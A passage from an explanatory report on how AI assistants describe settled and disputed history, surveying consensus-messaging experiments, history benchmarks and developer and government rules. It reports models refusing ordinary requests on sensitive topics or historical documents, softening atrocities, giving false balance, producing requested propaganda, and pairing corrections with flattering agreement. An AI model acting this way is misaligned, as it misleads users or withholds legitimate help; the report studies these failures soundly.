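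The second version of the message in the 27-country test added that 88% of climate experts agree that climate change is a crisis. It changed belief, worry and support for action no more than the 97% message did. The researchers suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade, because even small signs of dissent can weaken such messages. But participants had already guessed about 84%, so most of them learned little from the figure. On either explanation, an assistant shouldn't expect "most historians" to persuade readers as much as "nearly all historians".

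Hearing about a consensus can also change how people see the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* describes an experiment with 2,545 Americans in which people who heard how far climate scientists agree also revised their opinion of the scientists, especially of their skill. This change accounted for up to about 40% of the effect on belief in human-caused climate change. Near-unanimity could in principle also lower people's opinion of experts, because it could look like a sign of shared bias or collusion. Tucker's conditions for trusting a consensus address this suspicion, so an assistant could briefly mention the diversity of those who agree. Two attempts to improve people's view of climate scientists increased belief beyond what the consensus figure achieved.

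Where an assistant mentions agreement may also matter. Tschötschel describes a 2026 experiment in which Jan-Pascal Göbel and colleagues gave 943 Germans either the 97% message, a false figure of 55% or no message, and then showed them all an educational video. Those who saw the true figure learned more from the video, perhaps because they took it more seriously. An assistant therefore has some reason to mention the agreement on a settled claim before it explains the evidence. If a contrarian disputes the claim, the assistant may need to mention the agreement again after describing the objection.

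### When an AI writes the answer

Most of these experiments used news articles, tables or a single sentence. An assistant writes in fluent paragraphs, and readers may take that fluency as a sign of knowledge. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to test questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with how often the answers were right and with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer.

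Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an AI model's answers more than they should have, and that longer explanations raised their trust even when the extra length had nothing to do with accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, people's estimates of the answers' accuracy came closer to the truth, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

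The models in that experiment are now old, but readers probably still tend to trust a longer explanation. This tendency is a problem for all three views. A careful two-sided answer on July 1914 is long, and so is a credence with its reasons. The remedy is also harder to apply to disputed history, which has no answer key to show whether answers worded with more doubt are more likely to be wrong.

Two papers examine how people respond to AI-written history. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to read about events that few of them knew well and then tested what they remembered. In the first experiment, 193 people read either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. In the second, about 1,900 people read either AI summaries or Wikipedia text about that strike and about student protests in 1968 that led American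 universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

Readers of the AI summaries remembered more facts in both experiments, whether or not they knew an AI had written the summaries. In the first experiment, this may be partly because the researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. Still, if people remember what an assistant writes, they may also remember a claim it wrongly called settled.

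Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on people's politics in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Their 1,912 participants read about the same two events and seem to be the same people as in the second experiment on memory, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Some read Wikipedia, some read an ordinary GPT-4o summary, and others read summaries that the researchers had deliberately slanted to be liberal or conservative. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

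| What people read | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| AI summary with a conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| Ordinary AI summary | 3.57 |
| AI summary with a liberal slant | 3.67 |

The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives. The ordinary summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point relative to Wikipedia, which was detectable across all readers but not within any one political group. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound if someone often uses chatbots for facts.

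The comparison measures only the difference between the ordinary summary and Wikipedia, so it can't show that the summary was biased and Wikipedia neutral. The researchers also didn't ask readers what they thought historians believed. But the experiment does reveal a limit of grading. An answer about the Seattle strike could label every claim correctly and still sway readers through the facts it included, because a label describes how well supported a claim is, not why the assistant chose it.

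### Whether the results carry over to history

These results on climate change could be a poor guide to most historical questions. In the 27-country test, about 72% of participants underestimated how far scientists agree, so one message could correct most people in the same direction. Beliefs about 1914 vary more. In the polls mentioned earlier, most Britons blamed Germany and its ally, while most Germans thought their country no more to blame than others. If an assistant told both groups that historians are divided, it would be asking them to give up certainty in opposing views. On obscure subjects, readers may have no impression to correct.

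The climate message also includes a number based on a count, and Koehler's readers had exact percentages. An assistant can rarely offer either for history. "Nearly all historians" might work as well as "97%", but there is reason to doubt it, given the evidence that people misread verbal terms.

Readers must also think that historians are competent and fair. National identity could undermine that trust more than political ideology does. The 27-country test is encouraging about ideology. The message corrected the beliefs of right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists at least as much as those of others, mainly because they started further from the truth. But accepting what climate scientists think doesn't require anyone to accept that their grandparents' generation committed a crime. Most genocide scholars hold that the Ottoman killings of Armenians from 1915 were genocide,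 and the Turkish government rejects this. A Turkish reader who hears that scholars agree may conclude that the scholars are hostile to Turkey. Mentioning that they include Turkish historians, such as Taner Akçam, might help, but this needs testing.

An experiment by Bertjan Doosje and colleagues (1998) suggests how national feeling might affect the way people read two-sided answers. They gave Dutch students favourable, unfavourable or mixed accounts of their country's colonial rule in Indonesia. Among students given a mixed account, those who identified strongly with the Netherlands felt less guilt about the past than those who identified weakly. The mixed account seems to have left the first group room to dwell on the good. The parallel is loose because the accounts described what the Dutch had done, not what historians thought. Still, an answer that sets out rival accounts without grading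 them gives readers similar room to pick the one that flatters their country.

Researchers could test these doubts by giving people in Britain, Germany and Serbia the same answer about July 1914 in three versions, one with graded wording, one with a stated credence and one that only sets out the rival accounts. They could then use Koehler's question and ask readers how many of 20 specialists would accept that Germany was chiefly to blame. To score the replies, they would first have to poll specialists. An experiment on whether two-sided wording makes settled facts look doubtful could start with claims such as who declared war on whom, which wouldn't need a poll.

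## How current assistants handle settled and disputed history

An assistant can mislead people by treating a settled claim as open or a disputed one as settled. Most published tests can detect only one of these errors. Some use questions with a known answer and penalise doubt, so an assistant that was firm about everything would do well on them. Others penalise certainty on questions without a known answer, and an assistant would do well on those by hedging everything.

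### Settled events and neutral requests

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested how language models describe events that governments or political movements have misrepresented. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event they wrote two accounts, one based on mainstream scholarship and one on a documented distortion. One example is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated nearby villages. In the distorted account, it was a small industrial accident, and reports of radiation were rumours or foreign lies.

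A language model then wrote 11 requests about each event, in formats that people might ask for. These included a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post, a commemorative speech, a fact check, and a pair of arguments for and against a claim. Five models answered all 5,500 requests. Three other models judged each answer by comparing it with the factual and distorted accounts. An answer failed if at least two judges found that it did not side with the factual account. The researchers then repeated the test with requests that explicitly asked for the distorted version.

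| Model | Failed after a neutral request | Failed when asked for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

After neutral requests, the models rarely stated the distorted version as fact. The judges found this in between 0.8% (GPT-4.1-mini) and 4.2% (Mistral-7B) of each model's failed answers, or about one in 1,000 of all answers from GPT-4.1-mini and one in 75 from Mistral-7B.

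Far more often, the models softened what had happened. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Softening accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and false balance for another 28.5%. False balance made up 44.7% of Grok-3-mini's failures. A sentence such as "It is settled that many people were displaced" could state the level of agreement correctly and still leave out a massacre.

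The failure rates also include answers with only small faults. The judges rated about a quarter of Qwen3-32B's failed answers as mostly factual, with some hedging or minor errors.

Failure rates differed greatly by the format requested. Assistants failed most often on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least often on fact checks, data records and textbook chapters. Short or ceremonial texts leave less room for detail and call for more tact, but the scoring also explains part of the gap. One request for debate arguments asked for a paragraph on each side, yet the judges had to fail any answer that didn't leave readers with the factual account. An assistant could therefore fail for false balance by doing exactly what the user asked.

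Some failures were fabrications. One request was for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. The model described a dam burst that swept villages away. No government ever promoted that story, so the error came from missing knowledge, and better wording about consensus would not have prevented it.

Lack of knowledge may also explain why failure rates varied so much by country. The researchers suggest that models learn less about countries with little documentation in English. Answers about Germany failed 11.4% of the time and answers about Russia and the Soviet Union 12.2%, compared with 38.4% for Guinea, which had 50 events in the dataset. Iran had the highest rate, 52.7%, but the dataset included only one event for it.

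### What the test could not measure

No professional historians helped write the accounts or check the scores. Five graduate students who study language technology reviewed 30 answers, and the model judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2% of the time. The judges differed a good deal, with one failing 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another 28.2%. But all three ranked Grok-3-mini first and Mistral-7B last, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

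The test also examined models without the instructions that companies add for their products. Grok-3-mini had the lowest failure rate, but in May 2025 the Grok assistant on X questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered.

The test also can't detect false consensus, which is a larger limitation. Each event comes with one account marked true and one marked false, so "historians disagree" is never the right answer. Judges are also instructed to forgive death tolls above the reference figure and to penalise only answers that understate the harm. An assistant could say that 10 million people died in the Soviet famine in Ukraine and still pass, although the demographers' estimates given earlier range from 2.6 to 3.9 million.

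Some of the paired accounts also mix facts with judgements. Historians agree that China invaded Vietnam in February 1979, which official Chinese accounts called a "self-defensive counterattack". Whether earlier border clashes justified the invasion depends partly on what a state may do when provoked, as in the argument over Russian mobilisation in 1914. An assistant that stated the invasion as fact and attributed the justification to Beijing would be answering well, but judges looking for a clear rejection of the Chinese version might fail the answer.

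### When the user asks for the false version

Ortu and colleagues call the results for explicit requests a "systemic robustness failure". The models complied with most of these requests, but complying is not always the same fault as misinforming someone.

Suppose a user asks for a speech in which a Soviet official plays down Kyshtym. The assistant hasn't deceived anyone by writing it, because the user asked for a one-sided speech and may need it for a novel or a classroom exercise. But in the pass-or-fail scores, this speech counts the same as an answer that gives the Soviet story to someone who only asked what happened. The scores also don't distinguish an answer that asserts the false version from one that reports it as what "some argue", though the judges' finer scale does.

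Compliance is more harmful when the text will reach people who never saw the request, such as museum visitors and pupils, who assume that labels and textbooks are true. It is also more harmful when a user already believes the distorted version and asks the assistant to "expose the truth". That user is asking for confirmation, and an assistant that supplies it is misinforming them. Many of the requests resemble this case because the researchers had them written to sound as if they came from people with strong ideological convictions.

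A sensible policy would therefore depend on the format. An assistant could write the official's speech and add one sentence on what really happened at Kyshtym. It should refuse to write a textbook chapter that denies the disaster, and offer an accurate one instead. These models seldom resisted, as the figures of 80.7% to 96.9% show, but the figures don't measure how often the text would have deceived a reader.

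### Recent propaganda

News organisations run similar tests on current events. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories and did better than search engines at not passing them on. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran the test with researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026.

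This is encouraging, because the stories were so recent that the chatbots can't have had much time to learn about them in training. But debunking a new rumour differs from describing an old atrocity plainly, and a test built on false stories, like HistoricalMisinfo, can't show whether a chatbot overstates agreement.

The country where a chatbot was developed also matters. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal doesn't spread a falsehood, but it also doesn't correct a user who already believes one.

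An assistant's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. Euronews (2025) cites a test by the French newspaper *Les Echos* in which the chatbot of the French company Mistral repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. People checking a claim about another country might benefit from also asking in that country's language, although on sensitive subjects the answers could include official propaganda.

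### Do models admit that a question is disputed?

In *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,941 questions that they considered debatable. They tested 12 models on 1,000 of them, without hinting that people disagree about the answers. Another model then judged whether each answer acknowledged a dispute, a measure the researchers call dispute awareness.

The models usually acknowledged a dispute. GPT-4o did so in 95.2% or 97.9% of its answers, depending on which model checked them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 85.6% or 92.0%. Even the weakest model, Phi-3 mini, did so in 71.6% or 79.4%. Small differences between models mean little, because the automatic check matched human labels at most about 80% of the time.

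It's hard to know whether high scores are good, because all the questions are supposed to be debatable. A model that began every answer with "This is debated" would get a perfect score. One of the questions is how crop circles form, and the viewpoints the researchers collected for it include visits by extraterrestrials. There is no serious dispute that people make crop circles. In 1991 two Englishmen, Doug Bower and Dave Chorley, admitted that they had been making them for years. An assistant that said plainly that people make them would lose marks. Xu and colleagues warn that developers could use the measure to build models that present settled facts as open debates.

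On a sample of 200 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 86.5% to 98% when the researchers told it that the questions were debatable and asked for detailed answers. A developer could probably get a similar rise by adding one line to an assistant's instructions. That line might also make the assistant hedge about settled topics such as Kyshtym, but the test couldn't detect this because it included no settled questions.

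The researchers also measured how many viewpoints an answer covered, by checking how easily a small language model could reproduce each viewpoint after reading the answer. GPT-4o ranked first, with answers averaging 434 tokens (words or parts of words), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked eighth, with 199. Some models that wrote long answers ranked lower, but a short answer will usually leave viewpoints out. An assistant that follows the pluralist approach therefore has to choose between covering all the viewpoints and being brief enough for people to read.

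### Taking sides when asked to judge

A model that hedges in its own answers may still pick a side when it compares other people's. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models in several roles on about 900 questions on which people disagree, mostly about ethics, taste, social customs and politics. When answering, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, it compared two short essays that argued opposite sides and could declare a tie. In a third set-up, two copies of the model debated for three rounds and a third copy chose the winner or declared a tie.

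The models were often neutral when they answered questions themselves but rarely when they acted as judges. On controversial questions, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when a model compared two essays than when it answered for itself, and 35 to 75 points lower after a debate.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models had hidden opinions. A judge can prefer the better-written essay without accepting its conclusion, and the researchers noticed that the models paid a lot of attention to reasoning and presentation. But the frequency of ties depended mainly on which model was judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in roughly one debate in ten and Llama 3.1 8B in nearly two-thirds, regardless of which models were debating. Ties therefore seem to reflect the judging model's tendencies more than the strength of the arguments.

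The answering models' neutrality is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers offered "debatable" as an option. When they left it out in a trial with GPT-4o, the model often picked a side. People who ask "Was Germany to blame for the First World War?" don't usually add that "historians disagree" is an acceptable answer. The high scores in DebateQA don't contradict this, since an answer can mention a dispute and then take a side.

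Users ask assistants to judge between historians with questions like "Who is more convincing on 1914, Clark or Hastings?" Developers also use one model to judge another's answers during training. If the judging model gives higher scores to essays that blame Germany, training may unintentionally push the other model towards presenting a false consensus.

This benchmark has its own doubtful items. For example, it lists "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" as a question without a consensus. Many believers say yes, but specialists in ancient history and human origins don't treat Genesis as a record of the first two people. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether the question belongs there. The right label depends on whose disagreement counts, as it does with historians' opinions.

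### How models respond to sceptical users

A user who doubts a settled claim might push an assistant into false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). The models answered questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from a user who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Across 135,000 answers, Cheon counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented two sides as comparable.

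None of the models responded to sceptical users with false balance. On climate, Llama used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen used somewhat more and softened its tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. At best, they were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. This suggests that Mistral's internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt, so its steadiness may not be a strength.

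Llama did less well on other subjects and in longer conversations. When the user was sceptical, its rebuttals became weaker for vaccine myths and stronger for climate myths. Over five rounds of growing scepticism about climate change, it rebutted myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly.

Assistants may react differently to Holocaust deniers and other people who reject settled history, so the climate result may not carry over. Growing firmer under challenge is also good only when the claim is settled. If a user questions Germany's responsibility for the outbreak of war in 1914 and the assistant insists on it more strongly, the assistant moves towards presenting a consensus that doesn't exist.

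*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond when a user mentions a false belief while asking for something else. It covered English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and took the false statements from exam questions in many subjects, including history. Some requests asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student wanted search terms for revision or a professor wanted academic papers, and each mentioned the false statement as the topic.

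When users wanted search terms or papers, 65.3% of the answers contained some objection to the false statement. In 29.4% of all these answers, the model mixed its objection with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its answers. The models objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most objections were indirect.

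These answers averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained an objection. The accompanying experiment found that indirect corrections often left readers' beliefs unchanged. For settled history, an assistant should put the correction first. If a student asks for sources on "Germany's declaration of war on Serbia in July 1914", the answer should begin by saying that Austria-Hungary declared that war.

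Indirect wording isn't always a fault, though. The researchers classed "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" as indirect. That phrase would be far too gentle for a wrong date, but it would fairly describe how many historians see the view that Germany alone caused the war. The test counted every statement as either true or false, so it could not reward a model for using such phrases only for disputed claims.

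The researchers also tried starting each answer with "Wait a minute". This made the models object more often, and in English some objected about as often as when users asked directly whether the statement was true. But some models also began to object to true statements. An instruction that makes an assistant more critical can therefore lead it to cast doubt on settled claims as well as correct false ones.

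### How models respond to the documents they find

An assistant with web search reads a few pages before it answers, and those pages can change its conclusion. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured this on 107 contested issues from *Britannica*'s ProCon website, using human-written arguments for each side. They tested five models on all the issues and four more on the ten on which the first five disagreed most. Each model had to choose between two positions, first without documents and then after reading arguments that were balanced, mostly one-sided or entirely one-sided.

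Even without documents, at least 95% of the answers favoured the same position in 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue. Every model except Claude Opus 4 consistently called Ronald Reagan an effective president. These results partly reflect the forced choice, which did not let the models say that people disagree.

The documents changed many of these positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. A single dissenting document could also have a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B read only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, all its answers were negative. After the researchers added one argument in favour, only 6.7% were negative.

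Giving models documents also reduced refusals. Without documents, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on reparations for slavery in 74.4% of trials. It stopped refusing once it had read some arguments, even balanced ones.

It's good for an assistant to change its conclusion in response to strong evidence, and one that weighs the evidence itself has to. The experiment can't show whether the models changed their conclusions because the arguments were strong or simply because the documents included them. Either way, the choice of documents matters a great deal. If a search about July 1914 returns three articles that follow Clark and none that follows Hastings, the assistant may present shared responsibility as the accepted view. It could reduce this risk by starting from a review of the debate, as Wikipedia's policy recommends, and by telling the user when all the pages it found take the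 same side.

### Gaps in knowledge and changing answers

To judge how well supported a claim is, an assistant needs to know something about the evidence. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested this in August 2024 in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, using Seshat's four codes for attested and inferred facts. Scores ranged from 33.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 46.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 25% for guessing. The scores are averages across the four codes, so a model could not do well just by choosing the most common one.

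The models also struggled when they didn't have to distinguish direct from indirect evidence and only had to choose between "present" and "absent." GPT-4o scored highest on these questions, at 63.2%; guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo, which led the four-choice test, had scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high school world history. A developer who looked only at the school test would have greatly overestimated how much the model knew about the societies in Seshat.

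The stronger models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. They tended to do better on very early periods than on recent ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% for 8000–6000 BC but 38.7% for the years after AD 1500.

These results are for models more than two years old and shouldn't be quoted as a description of today's assistants. A newer paper, Hutchinson's *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), supports the general pattern. It compared five tests of historical knowledge and reasoning. Scores fell sharply when researchers removed questions that models might have seen in training, moved from Western to global history, or asked for written answers instead of multiple choice. Hutchinson submitted the paper in November 2025, so its judgement that historical reasoning is beyond the best models applies to those available by then.

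Tests that ask each question once can also miss answers that change from one conversation to the next. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) describes how its author, a historian at the University of Leeds, asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book of 1938. She wanted the exact publication date because it affects how the book fits into that year's escalating persecution of Jews. ChatGPT first named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author, but Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. After she corrected it, ChatGPT pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary. She checked the entry and found that it was real.

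In a later session, ChatGPT told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to what it called a scholarly resource, which was a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to Streicher. She found all of these answers equally confident.

Historians don't disagree about the author's name or about whether the diary entry exists, which anyone with the published diary can check. If an assistant sounds equally sure when it is right and when it contradicts itself, readers can't judge from its tone how far historians agree. A fixed scale wouldn't solve this either, because an assistant could just as easily label both answers "settled". As with the probabilities discussed earlier, asking the same question in several new chats is an easy way to check for contradictions.

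Waddington reports other failures. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart and invented a context to match. One system replied that it couldn't analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler discussed plans for war, although students have worked with the document for decades. Four models she asked about forest management left out Indigenous practices. Like softening, such an omission is hard to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true.

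Her cases show that these failures happen, but not how often, because she doesn't say how many correct answers she received in the same period. She also describes the tools as useful for building databases and finding records she hadn't known about.

### Which results apply to the assistants of late 2026?

Most of the detailed measurements come from models that companies have since replaced.

| Source | Models or products tested | Kind of claim |
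|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and others, in August 2024 | Facts about past societies |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ten others | Debatable questions |
| Radharapu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three others | Questions without a consensus |
| Triedman and Shmatikov | Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 and seven others | Matters of opinion |
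| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, Grok-3-mini and three others | Settled events |
| Cheon | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Settled science |
| *Pushback in a Haystack* | GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five others | False exam statements |
| Huo | Public chatbots and search engines in 2026 | Recent propaganda |
| Lin and Blachez | 17 public chatbots in 2026 | Pro-China falsehoods |
| Waddington | Several public assistants, up to 2026 | Historical sources and facts |

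The best-supported finding about newer systems is that they usually, but not reliably, reject known falsehoods. *Pushback in a Haystack* and the two propaganda tests from August 2026 all support this, although none repeats the HistoricalMisinfo test, and their questions and scoring differ. Waddington did repeat her forestry question on a newer model in March 2026 and found the same omission, but that is only one question.

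The evidence on disputed questions is older. The studies of dispute awareness and of taking sides as a judge tested models from 2024, and the newest model in the experiment on documents, Claude Opus 4, dates from May 2025. None of these studies covers the leading models of December 2026, so their percentages can't be used as current error rates, and even the direction of the errors may have changed. In the authorship test, two recent Claude models were less confident than they should have been. If that caution extends to history, these models may now be more likely to hedge on settled claims than to overstate agreement on disputed ones.

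Repeating the HistoricalMisinfo test on current assistants would take little computing. The original experiments used about 50 hours on a single type of AI chip, and the researchers have published the data. They suggest that experts could add more competing accounts and notes on uncertainty. If the set included disputed events, such as the decisions of July 1914, an assistant that always sounded certain or always sounded doubtful would not score well.

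## Who decides what counts as the consensus

Before an assistant can describe how far historians agree, somebody has to choose whose opinion counts, and that choice can decide the answer, as the dispute over the Soviet famine in Ukraine shows. Developers now mostly make this choice through the rules they write for their models, and governments increasingly try to influence them.

### The rules developers publish

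*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, states that Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position, and that Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It describes giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty. This position is closest to the view that an assistant should weigh the evidence itself. If a Claude model had existed in 1985, it should have blamed the Soviet police for the Katyn massacre under these rules, whatever Moscow's official account.

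Under the constitution, Claude should by default be even-handed on political and social topics, keep its own opinions on hot-button political issues to itself, and try to represent several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". Settled claims don't meet that condition, and Claude is also supposed to stay factually accurate on sensitive subjects, so the guidance guards against false balance. But Claude has to judge for itself whether a consensus exists. It should also prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. This could be bad advice for describing a massacre, since Ortu and colleagues found that models softened atrocities more often than they denied them.

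Operators (Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude) can switch off balanced perspectives. Askell and colleagues give the example of a service that openly provides one-sided material for debate practice. But operators can't have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A university could therefore have Claude argue Fischer's case against Germany in a seminar, but not tell students that all historians accept it.

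OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is closer to Wikipedia's approach. Under the objectivity rule in the 2025 versions, models were to describe "significant views" fairly, especially those backed by academic studies, reputable news outlets or recognised experts, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support and evidence. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* adds that models may not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives. In effect, a model sets out rival accounts and indicates how well supported each one is by the attention it gives them, instead of grading them. Much depends on who counts as "recognised", since the recognised experts on Jefferson in 1990 were the biographers who had been wrong about Sally Hemings's children.

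The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for the date of a battle, but it gives little guidance on who was responsible for the First World War, because there is no authoritative answer to check against.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists objectivity as a "user-level" rule. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users and developers can explicitly override rules at this level. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does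 and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Disputed history is full of hard cases, and he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard ones.

Google has published less, but its overview of the Gemini app asks for a wide range of viewpoints when a question can't be verified from primary facts or authoritative sources and the user hasn't asked for one side. This is also close to setting out rival accounts, though the overview doesn't say what to do when the authoritative sources conflict.

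xAI began to publish the standing instructions for its Grok assistant in May 2025. An early version told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A later one told it to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. Like Anthropic, xAI wants its assistant to judge for itself, but it also tells the assistant in advance whom to distrust. Someone who follows that advice without examining the evidence will reject sound conclusions along with weak ones.

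None of these four companies has adopted a fixed scale of expert agreement.

### Measuring whether models follow the rules

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, had the best score at 89%. Guo and Wolfe don't give a separate figure for objectivity, and an average of fewer than three conversations per point would be too few to produce a useful one. They describe the test as low-resolution and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

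In November 2025, Anthropic tested models for even-handedness by giving them pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checking whether both got equally good replies. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. This kind of test suits disputed questions, such as whether Stalin intended a genocide. On a settled question, it would wrongly give full marks to an assistant that argued equally well that the Holocaust did and didn't happen. Grok's high score came between two episodes in which it repeated arguments used by Holocaust deniers.

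### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. One of its examples of bias was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, as Google's Gemini did in 2024.

The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

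On its own, the first principle would suit any of the three views, but the difficulty is who decides what is accurate. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, and lists systemic racism among the concepts it associates with that label. Many historians use that concept to explain events such as federal housing agencies in the 1930s marking Black neighbourhoods on maps as bad risks for mortgages. Nobody disputes the maps, but an official could treat the historians' explanation as ideology. In another order that March, Trump had accused others of rewriting American history and directed changes at the Smithsonian museums, which the American Historical Association publicly opposed.

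Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. By 11 March 2026 they had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. The rules cover only what the government buys, and they don't bind national security systems. Even so, according to Fortune, they put pressure on the whole industry, and a company may not want to maintain two versions of its model that describe the past differently.

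The minimum paperwork Vought asks for is fairly light and includes a summary of how the vendor trained and tested the model. Agencies may also ask for the instructions a model follows when reliable information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation", and for any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. Both would be worth publishing because they would show how a company tells its model to handle disputed history and where foreign law has changed the answers.

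The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies were still implementing it in May 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter on how to apply it.

### Events the Chinese state censors

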